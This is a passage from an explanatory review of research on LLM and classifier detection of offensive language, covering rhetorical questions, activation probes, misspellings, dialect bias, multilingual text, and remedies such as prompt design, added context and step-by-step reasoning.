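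Some rhetorical questions are also sarcastic, though how many is uncertain. "Can you read?" is both a rhetorical question and a sarcastic insult, since anyone arguing on a forum can obviously read. In the forums, words like "you" were the strongest sign that a rhetorical question was sarcastic. On Twitter, they were a sign that it wasn't, because many rhetorical questions there came from advertisers asking, for example, whether the reader had trouble sleeping.

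Studies differ in how they count rhetorical questions that are also sarcastic or ironic. Gerritsen put the "stinking cute" tweet under both sarcasm and rhetorical questions. Ravikiran and colleagues looked for irony only among the errors they hadn't already classed as rhetorical, which made the rhetorical category as large as possible.

### Asking models whether a question is rhetorical

In *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025) tested recognition of rhetorical questions separately from offence. Their dataset, SRAQ, contains 971 Reddit questions ending in "why", "what", "why not", "so" or "how". Such questions can be rhetorical or informational, meaning the writer wants an answer. For example, someone can use "Why not?" to accept an invitation to coffee, or to ask for a reason after being told not to take the usual route. Two annotators agreed on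 the test questions with a kappa of 0.66, so people found some of them difficult too.

The models saw the paragraph containing the question. These are the shares of each type that some of them labelled correctly.

| Model | Rhetorical | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 72% |
| o3 | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on SRAQ | 77% | 86% |

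Ikumariegbe and colleagues report that models more often mistook rhetorical questions for informational ones than the reverse. This is partly because two-thirds of the test questions are rhetorical, which left more of them to get wrong. GPT-4o misclassified a slightly larger share of the informational questions than of the rhetorical ones, and Llama 3.1 called nearly everything rhetorical. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

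### Linear probes

A model's answer may not reflect everything it has computed. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

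Researchers choose the probe's weights using labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. The simplest method sets the weights by taking the average activations for rhetorical questions and subtracting the average for informational ones. If the probe's scores separate the two types in new texts, the activations contain information about the difference.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, applied three kinds of probe to several models, mainly Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used SRAQ and a set of 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it. For each text, they took the activations at the last token and compressed them to 64 numbers.

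The probes' AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen rhetorical question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen informational one. Guessing would give 0.5. The two trained probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on SRAQ. A probe built on one dataset still reached about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other.

Yao and colleagues argue that the models don't have a single internal signal for "rhetorical", because probes from different datasets often ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. They ranked the same questions with a probe from each dataset and compared the top fifths of the two rankings. The number of questions in both top fifths, divided by the number in at least one, was often below 0.2. Two random rankings would give about 0.11.

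The top-ranked examples suggest why. The simplest probe from SRAQ favoured long passages that used questions to structure an argument, such as "But what does it accomplish? Nothing". The one from Twitter favoured short, punchy questions, and the annotators had labelled its second-ranked example on SRAQ as informational.

Some of the success on SRAQ may also come from a superficial cue, the question's position in the comment. Among the test questions ending in "why", 57% of the informational ones are the last sentence of the comment, compared with 9% of the rhetorical ones. A rule based only on whether the question comes last would have an AUROC of 0.74 for those questions, and a probe that reads the last token could easily detect this cue. But it can't explain the transfer between datasets, because the Twitter texts always end with the question.

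### Missing information or unused information

These results make it likely that the models represent the difference at least in part, but they don't show that the models use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, warns that a probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's output, or can itself learn the task from surface patterns.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to encode information that it doesn't use in its answers. Yao and colleagues could separate rhetorical from informational questions in its activations too, yet when Ikumariegbe and colleagues asked it directly, it labelled 78% of the informational questions rhetorical. But the only problem may be a badly placed cutoff between the two labels. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model asked whether conclusions were valid answered "yes" every time, while a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96.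 The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. A misplaced cutoff doesn't explain every such gap, since on a grammar task in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe scored 1.000 while a model's answers and its output scores both stood at 0.792.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour by adding it to Qwen3-32B's activations while the model wrote follow-up questions for 400 tweets. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). The ratings rose as the researchers added more of the direction, reaching around 7 in some layers, so the direction influences how the model writes questions. They didn't test whether it also influences how the model judges an insulting question, and neither dataset has labels for offence.

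To settle whether a detector uses this information, researchers could remove it and check whether the detector's judgments of offence change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) developed this method for grammatical properties that a probe could detect in a language model. After each removal, the model's accuracy at predicting words ranged from 7% to 94%, depending on the property, so it relied heavily on some properties and hardly at all on others. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls, which are removing the same amount of random information and adding the property back to see whether performance recovers.

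To use probes to study offence detection, researchers would need questions that are rhetorical in one context and sincere in another, with human labels for whether each use is rhetorical and whether it is offensive. They would have to probe the model while it judges offence, because a different prompt may produce different activations.

| Probe on new questions | Effect of removal on judgments of offence | What it would mean |
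|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not applicable | The model lacks the information, or holds it in a form a linear probe can't read |
| Succeeds | No greater than random removal | The model has the information but doesn't use it |
| Succeeds | More errors than random removal | The model uses the information, and its remaining errors have another cause |

Removing one direction wouldn't be enough, because the 2026 results suggest that several directions contain the signal. The second outcome could also occur just because the model's cutoff was in the wrong place, so the researchers should record its scores for "offensive" and "not offensive" as well as its answers.

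A model that recognises every rhetorical question still has to work out what each one asserts. "Who doesn't love pizza?" is as rhetorical as the question about an honest day's work, but it is harmless. A simpler experiment, which needs no access to activations, would isolate this step by giving the model the question and then the statement it implies, "Nobody from that country has ever done an honest day's work." If annotators find both offensive and the model flags only the statement, it is failing to infer the assertion from the question. If it flags neither, the question form isn't the problem.

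## Tests on ungrammatical, dialect and misspelled text

Unusual spelling, dialect and mixed languages can stop a detector from recognising the words in a post, which it must do before it can work out what a question asserts or whether praise is sincere. Annotators put all of these under "ungrammatical", but typing errors mostly make detectors miss offensive posts, while dialect has often made them flag harmless ones. People also disguise words on purpose and, as Nozza and Hovy (2022) note in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, constantly create new forms, so no fixed word list stays complete.

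### How a model reads a misspelled word

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and its misspelling "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg". Neither token relates to age, and the combination is probably very rare in the training data.

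A language model can often rebuild a word from its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied this process in the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. In the first layers, the last piece of a word takes in information from the earlier pieces, and later layers add a representation of the whole word. The team split common words into arbitrary pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activations at the last piece matched "cats" more closely than any other word. The original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93% of the words split this way, but for only 66% of those split by random typing errors.

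An imperfect match leaves a detector with weaker evidence. In the earlier example of a classifier with a single input for swear words (b = −2.54, w = 2.94), a correctly spelled swear word gives a probability of 0.60. If a misspelling leaves half the evidence, so that x = 0.5, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.54 − 1.47)) ≈ 0.26

and the post passes at a threshold of 0.5. A misspelled harmless word has no such evidence to lose, so typing errors should mainly cause false negatives.

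The damage also depends on the tokeniser. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs with no split words. Some of that difference may arise because texts with split words contain rarer words, which could be harder for other reasons.

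### Typing errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates real typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key. They tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, in 12 languages. When the models had to classify how two sentences relate, one error per ten words hardly changed Qwen3's score. Its accuracy in mathematics fell more, from around 40% to around 27% at seven errors per ten words. Larger models lost proportionally less. Typing errors lowered the average score of the smallest Gemma 3 model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%.

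Offence detection is also a classification task, so these results are encouraging. But in a short insult, the misspelled word may be the only offensive one. Errors can also be much more frequent than one in ten. "ur such an idoit lol go bak to skool" has four non-standard spellings in nine words, not counting "lol". However, people across the internet misspell these words in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues found that models performed better on realistic errors than on random ones, and suggested that the training data may have contained similar errors.

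HateCheck provides more direct evidence because it includes hateful sentences with altered spelling. Llama 3 8B caught nearly all of these, many of which the BERT classifiers of 2020 had missed. Wang and Song tested four 2026 models, whose overall scores imply that each missed at most about 9% of all the hateful sentences, with or without altered spelling.

Other tests had mixed results, partly because some used much stronger models than others. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that GPT-4, from 2023, handled misspellings almost as well as people do. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found that real typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history hurt the performance of every model it tested, but the largest had only 13 billion parameters. Ordinary misspellings are therefore unlikely to cause many of the errors that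 the best current models make.

### African American English in 2019

The best-known evidence on dialect is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). They trained one classifier on the 25,000 tweets collected with Hatebase terms and another on a separate 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second labelled 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

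The 46.3% figure may overstate how often the first classifier flagged harmless tweets. The first collection had separate labels for hate speech and offensive language, so a hateful tweet labelled merely offensive apparently also counted as an error. The second comparison has a similar weakness, but the gap between dialects is large in both. The first classifier also rarely made the opposite mistake on African American English, labelling only 1.1% of offensive or hateful tweets harmless, compared with 7.9% in white-aligned English.

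The classifiers had learned much of this from the labels. In the first collection, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". Annotators may have misread the dialect, in which some words that are rude elsewhere can be neutral. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though the two can mean the same thing in African American English.

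To test this explanation, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. When workers had no information about dialect, they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the likely dialect and asked workers to consider what it suggested about the author's race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result still shows that the label treated as correct depended on what workers knew about the writer.

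Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, had two linguistics students relabel 400 tweets from the Hatebase collection. Under Hou's rules, aggressive words were toxic only if the writer aimed them at someone. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the tweets, but with the original labels no more often than by chance. Hou considered these tweets fairly clear-cut, so such a complete mismatch is surprising, and it is doubtful evidence of how much of the disagreement came from dialect.

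In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias more widely, in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

### Dialect in newer tests

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, an older classifier that is still widely used, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard English. The averages don't show how many of the high scores were mistakes, since the texts may also have differed in content.

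Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same text. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in five varieties of English. The table shows the share of prompts flagged by NSFW-T, an open classifier based on a small version of BERT, and by OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless, NSFW-T | Toxic, NSFW-T | Toxic, OpenAI |
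|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

Depending on the detector, dialect can lead to more false flags or more missed toxic text. NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. Its toxicity score for one description of an unmade bed rose from 0.07 to 0.69. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed slightly more of the toxic ones in most dialects than in the standard varieties. It caught 24% of toxic prompts in Bavarian, compared with 32% in standard German.

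Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting only to unfamiliar text. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a measure of similarity in meaning. With errors matched to African American English, NSFW-T caught 3.8 percentage points fewer toxic prompts, and its results on harmless prompts hardly changed. It caught 16.5 points more toxic prompts when they were written in the dialect itself, so the classifier was treating features of the dialect as signs of toxicity. For OpenAI's service, typing errors alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost on Jamaican English, so unfamiliar text in general probably explains much of that loss.

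These results may not carry over to insults on social media because the prompts describe pictures. No native speakers checked the dialect, which GPT-5.4 may have exaggerated.

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small LLMs rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties from ten language groups on a scale from 1 to 5. The models matched the human ratings only about 49% of the time. On average, a model's accuracy in a dialect differed from its accuracy in the standard language by about 4 percentage points. This comparison can miss differences in how a model treats two varieties, because it could rate one too harshly and the other too leniently and be equally inaccurate in both.

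Research on other tasks suggests that general-purpose LLMs still handle African American English less well than standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters were more likely to continue text in the dialect with standard English than with the dialect itself. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly.

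One likely cause is a lack of training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Biased filters can therefore leave later models with fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

### Danish comments and noisy text

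Danish has about six million speakers and little labelled data for training detectors. In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (November 2026), Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, all released in 2024, on 3,289 comments from Facebook and Reddit, of which 425 were offensive. They used eleven prompt patterns, including a plain yes-or-no question, a sentence with a blank to fill in, a checklist, and instructions to judge from the victim's point of view.

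No pattern was best for every model. In the main comparison, the best F1 without fine-tuning was 0.68 on a test set with equal numbers of offensive and harmless comments, where always answering "offensive" would score 0.67. On the natural mix of comments, the best F1 was 0.45, and always answering "offensive" would score 0.23. Fine-tuning raised the best scores to 0.84 on the balanced set and 0.62 on the natural mix. The basic prompt asked about hate speech, but the labels followed OLID and counted any profanity as offensive, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably correct answers to the prompt.

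Many other errors had nothing to do with understanding Danish. The scoring software counted any output that broke the required format as "not offensive". Between 86% and 98% of the outputs for the fill-in-the-blank pattern broke the format, depending on the model, as did 41% of Gemma's outputs for the plain yes-or-no question. Across all models and patterns, about 16% of the outputs broke the format, and these made up 21.5% of the outputs scored as "not offensive". A platform that handled unreadable answers in the same way would leave some insults up even if the model had recognised them.

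The team also fine-tuned and tested models on comments with the letters æ, ø and å replaced by ae, oe and aa. In a separate experiment, they kept the original letters and told the models to ignore noise such as misspellings, slang and odd punctuation. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the prompt patterns.

| Test set | Model | Standard | Letters replaced | Told to ignore noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
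| Equal numbers | Llama | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.547 |
| Equal numbers | Mistral | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.555 |
| Equal numbers | Gemma | 0.679 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Equal numbers | Qwen | 0.691 | 0.579 | 0.582 |
| Natural mix | Llama | 0.267 | 0.187 | 0.220 |
| Natural mix | Mistral | 0.283 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Natural mix | Gemma | 0.486 | 0.258 | 0.263 |
| Natural mix | Qwen | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.261 |

Replacing the Danish letters lowered the score in five of eight cases, and telling the models to ignore noise lowered it in six. Adl Zarabi and colleagues conclude that the letters carry useful information, and that the instruction is a distraction because the models already handle noise well enough without it.

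However, the two changes had similar effects. Gemma's score on the natural mix fell from 0.486 to 0.258 with the letters replaced and to 0.263 with the instruction, and the two changes also gave similar scores for Mistral and for Qwen. Replacing letters and adding an instruction have little in common, but both sets of runs limited the output to 20 tokens, while the standard runs allowed 100, a difference the team acknowledges. If a model gave its answer after the 20th token, the software would have missed it and scored the comment "not offensive". The shorter limit could therefore explain much of both drops. Each figure also comes from a single run with randomness in the output, so small differences mean little.

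The token counts also don't show whether word splitting is the main problem. Danish words with æ, ø or å averaged 2.1 to 3.2 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 for other words. If splitting were the main problem, replacing these letters might be expected to help, unless the new spellings split into even more tokens. The paper doesn't give token counts for the new spellings.

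### Mixed languages and unfamiliar scripts

Many people mix languages in a sentence or write a language in Latin letters because their keyboard makes this easier. Chakravarthi, Chinnappa and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Successful Shared Tasks on Offensive Language Identification for Dravidian Languages*, collected such comments from southern India. One begins "Andha dark small beans eppadi cook pannuvinga", Tamil and English for "How do you cook those dark small beans?" On comments written entirely in Latin letters, annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.69 in Malayalam and 0.73 in Tamil. People who know the languages can therefore judge most of these comments from the text alone.

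Some recent moderation models do much worse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested open systems on HateCheck and its translations. They measured how well each system ranked implicit hate, without slurs or swearing, above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech. The models' scores below are AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives a comparable figure for individual annotators, the average of their accuracy on the hateful sentences and their accuracy on the harmless ones.

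| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models did far better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly any better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard's training covered both languages, so training on a language is not enough to ensure accurate detection. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, compared with 61% in English, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, compared with 1% in English.

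The Hindi test used only Latin letters, so it can't show whether the script or the language caused the models' low scores. Script is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models did almost as badly on Arabic sentences written in Arabic script. The models may also have scored lower in every language because developers built them to check requests to chatbots.

A stronger model may have less trouble. GPT-5.6 Terra missed few of the Arabic comments that all the annotators had called sexist, although it over-flagged harmless ones. That test was probably easier because it included open as well as implicit sexism. Even so, the claim that ungrammatical text defeats current LLMs looks too broad, at least for Arabic dialects. The claim is more plausible for romanised Hindi and for languages with less training data, such as Kurdish and Sotho, where all three models that Faisal and colleagues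 tested did poorly. But those models were small too, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

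## Trials of prompts, context and training as remedies

Not every platform can afford to run the strongest models on every post, so researchers have tried other ways to improve detectors. They have changed the prompt, the training data, the context supplied with each post and how much the model reasons, and they have sent some posts to human reviewers.

### Splitting one question into two

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. The team replaced a single judgement with two questions. The first asks whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and the second asks whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. The team designed the questions for human annotators,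 who had agreed very little in a pilot with a single question (a kappa of 0.175).

GPT-5.2 then labelled 25,974 comments about immigration both ways. It flagged 30.2% with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions. On 1,200 comments that several people had also labelled, its agreement with the majority rose from 77.3% to 84.4%, almost entirely because it produced fewer false positives. The table shows the share of comments flagged in each of five topics.

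| Topic | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 33% | 62% | 34% |
| Hostility to a particular person | 13% | 35% | 16% |
| Crime and public safety | 44% | 65% | 48% |
| Islam | 66% | 87% | 63% |
| Border control | 33% | 78% | 82% |

On welfare, agreement on individual comments also rose, from 60% to 75%, so the improvement was real. On Islam, which had only 38 comments, GPT-5.2's overall flagging rate came close to the human one, but agreement fell from 68% to 50%, so it was often flagging the wrong comments.

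Results on border control didn't improve at all. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged under the single question criticised politicians, not immigrants. They included rhetorical questions about the 2015 border opening, such as "Who caused this in 2015?" Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, over-flagged the topic even more. The guidelines may be partly responsible, because they list calls for stricter borders as a form of negative portrayal. People following the same guidelines also disagreed. On the 13 border comments that several people labelled, pairs of annotators agreed only 61% of the time.

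Hakimi and colleagues credit the split with breaking a shortcut in which the model flagged text that combined words about immigration with a negative tone. That is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways too. The single question counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, while the second of the two new questions covers only people. The two-question prompt also included a request for a one-sentence reason for each answer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the narrower definition, since the tests on quoted hate showed that a definition alone can change a detector's errors. An experiment that split the question without rewording it would settle this.

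### Linguistic features as an intermediate step

Jaremko and colleagues split the task into questions about linguistic features that earlier researchers had linked to implicit abuse. They put these questions to LLMs and combined the answers to classify each sentence. For 2,221 sentences about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, they asked whether each one describes a single event or generalises, whether it presents the group as wrongdoers, and whether it presents the group as rejecting society's norms. Under a simple rule, a sentence counts as abusive if it generalises and presents the group in at least one of these two ways. "Muslims dislike peace" meets the rule, but a news report of one crime does not.

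This rule had a macro-F1 of 86.2 out of 100 with features from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 77.7 with features labelled by hand. In an earlier master's thesis on the same approach, *Hybrid Approaches in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Pardatscher, 2024), features from GPT-4 also gave better results than the human ones, but those from GPT-3.5 did not, and LLaMA-2's results were unsatisfactory.

The team also trained logistic regressions on the features and applied the method to two other collections, one of euphemistic insults ("You are truly the best at doing nothing") and one of insulting comparisons. The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt included examples. Some scores are calculated from published percentage changes.

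| Input to the final decision | Identity groups | Euphemisms | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question: "Is this sentence offensive?" | 82.4 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
| Five such questions, combined by training | 86.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| Linguistic features, combined by training | 85.8 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| Features and five questions together | 86.9 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| One human annotator | 81.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

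The features contributed little. A classifier trained only on answers to the five direct questions (whether a sentence was hateful, insulting, offensive, toxic or abusive) came within a point of the best score on all three collections. Training probably helped by adjusting how strict the final decision was. On euphemisms and comparisons, the features alone did worse than a single direct question.

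These scores are still good evidence against the view that LLMs can't handle implicit offence. When asked one direct question, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than a human annotator on identity groups and within three points on the other two collections. The human score is imprecise because it comes from one randomly chosen annotator. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) says LLMs still have limited understanding of sarcasm. GPT-4 did trail the annotator most on comparisons, which include sarcastic ones such as "You are as smart as a Neanderthal", but by less than three points.

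Crowdworkers wrote two of the three collections, so those two may differ from real posts. When Jaremko and colleagues tried ISHate, a more varied collection, they got much lower results than its creators had reported. They suspect inconsistent labels, since some plainly racist texts in ISHate are labelled harmless.

### Training on a model's labels

An LLM that labels posts well can also provide training data for a cheaper detector. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small BERT-style classifiers on three sets of labels: 3,800 human labels, GPT-5.2's labels for the same comments, and a larger set of 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels. The largest set cost about $28, compared with $316 for the human labels.

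| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers had a higher macro-F1 with the large set. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human labels, because only one annotator labelled each training comment, while the test labels were majority votes. Extra annotators would have made the human labels more reliable but more expensive.

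The classifiers also learned the LLMs' mistakes. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set, but four to five times that share of the false positives from classifiers trained on LLM labels, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu suggest training one model on sarcasm and hate speech together. The idea has some support from the Italian experiments, in which information about sarcasm improved hate detection. By contrast, training on disputed examples did little to improve results on tweets that divided annotators almost evenly.

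### Adding the conversation or background knowledge

In theory, context should help most with sarcasm and reported speech. The results of adding it have been mixed.

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four small multilingual models on English and Danish replies, with and without the comment each one answered. The annotators had seen both the reply and the comment. Adding the comment raised the best model's F1 score on hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67. The other three models' scores fell, one from 0.55 to 0.37.

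The same models also predicted whether a reply agreed with its parent comment, which should be much easier for a model that can see the parent. Seeing it raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 for three models and lowered the fourth's. The models evidently made poor use of the parent comment, which may still have contained useful information.

Newer and larger models can fail in the same way. Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the parent comment to see whether it would stop treating "you" as a sign of toxicity. Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels did not. Among replies, Haiku overstated the change in toxicity per level of depth by 1.29 percentage points without the parent and 1.59 with it. By contrast, human raters who saw the parent called 1.2% of a sample of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original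 raters, who hadn't seen it.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) found that the content of the parent tweet substantially improved the detection of abusive replies, while details of the users' accounts did not help. The labels came from Perspective API, which scores a comment's text by itself. If a reply's label didn't depend on the parent tweet, the parent can't have helped by revealing what the reply meant. It may have helped because some topics attract more abuse than others.

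*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from adding a two-sentence description of the video being commented on. The description raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. GPT-4.1 without the description had the highest precision (0.940) and flagged only 3.9% of harmless comments, so moderators who worry most about silencing people might still leave the description out. Researchers wrote the descriptions by hand and sometimes failed to anticipate what people would comment on.

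An LLM can write background notes for a post when no thread is available. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash explain each tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus, then gave the tweet and the notes to a small classifier. Macro-F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 when they converted the tweet and the notes into numbers separately. It reached only 0.73 when they joined the two texts first, and fell to 0.71 with two more elaborate methods. An older technique that looked words up in a knowledge base reached 0.74. The prompt also asked Gemini to explain implicit meanings and rhetorical devices, so the notes may have helped by interpreting the tweet rather than by supplying facts.

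A short calculation shows why gains are often small. Let q be the share of posts that a detector can classify correctly only with context, g the share of these that it gets right once it has the context, and h the share of all other posts that the extra text causes it to get wrong. The change in accuracy is then

qg − (1 − q)h

If 5% of posts are ambiguous without context, and adding context corrects the classifier's label for 60% of those, it fixes 3% of all posts. If the extra text also causes errors on 2% of the other posts, accuracy rises by only 1.1 percentage points, and if it causes errors on 4% of them, accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Context would therefore help more if a platform supplied it only for posts that seem ambiguous without it.

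A high q doesn't guarantee a gain either. Brook and Markov describe a 2021 experiment by Menini and colleagues in which showing annotators the conversation reduced the share of posts they called abusive from 18% to 10%. So at least 8% of the labels depended on context, but adding the relevant earlier posts to the classifier's input made it less accurate.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Tests that separate written reasoning from other changes give less support to the common view that it significantly improves the detection of subtle abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, expresses this view.

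Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. One prompt gave a definition of antisemitism with examples. Another added "Let's think step by step", and a third, which they call Guided-CoT, listed five steps:

1. Break the post down to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for hidden tones and forms, including sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reports.
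3. Check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Decide whether the author's attitude to the Jewish community is favourable.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of about 0.57 on antisemitic tweets, with or without the instruction "Let's think step by step". A prompt that listed five steps to check raised its F1 to 0.66. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13 points higher with the five steps than with "Let's think step by step". QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.58 with the five steps, about the same as Mistral 24B, which did not have that training.

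The team then removed one step at a time. Removing the second, third or fifth lowered performance. Removing the first made little difference for most models, and most may have done better without the fourth. The useful steps direct the model to consider sarcasm, quotation and the writer's attitude. Nobody tested the questions in these steps with yes-or-no answers and no written reasoning, so the gain may come from the questions alone.

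Hakimi and colleagues tested reasoning more cleanly by running Qwen3.5 on the same two questions with its reasoning switched on and off. It agreed with the human majority on 80.3% of comments with reasoning and 78.9% without. Classifiers trained on the two full sets of labels differed by at most 0.008 in macro-F1, and neither set was consistently better. The run with reasoning took 26 hours of processor time, compared with 2.5 without. The limited benefit of reasoning fits the results of the sarcasm benchmark on which step-by-step instructions usually lowered GPT-4's scores.

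Reasoning could still help if a model reached the right intermediate conclusion. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tested this by giving three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters the steps that connect a polite-sounding post to its hostile conclusion. The models detected more hateful posts as they received more of these steps. The paper concludes that they could recognise explicit hostility but had failed to infer it from the posts. That conclusion is reasonable, but spelling out a hostile argument also adds hostile text to the input. Supplying comparable steps for harmless posts would show whether the models were following the argument or reacting to its wording.

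### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform can try to catch a model's errors instead of correcting them. The software accepts a label when the model's confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining posts to moderators. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

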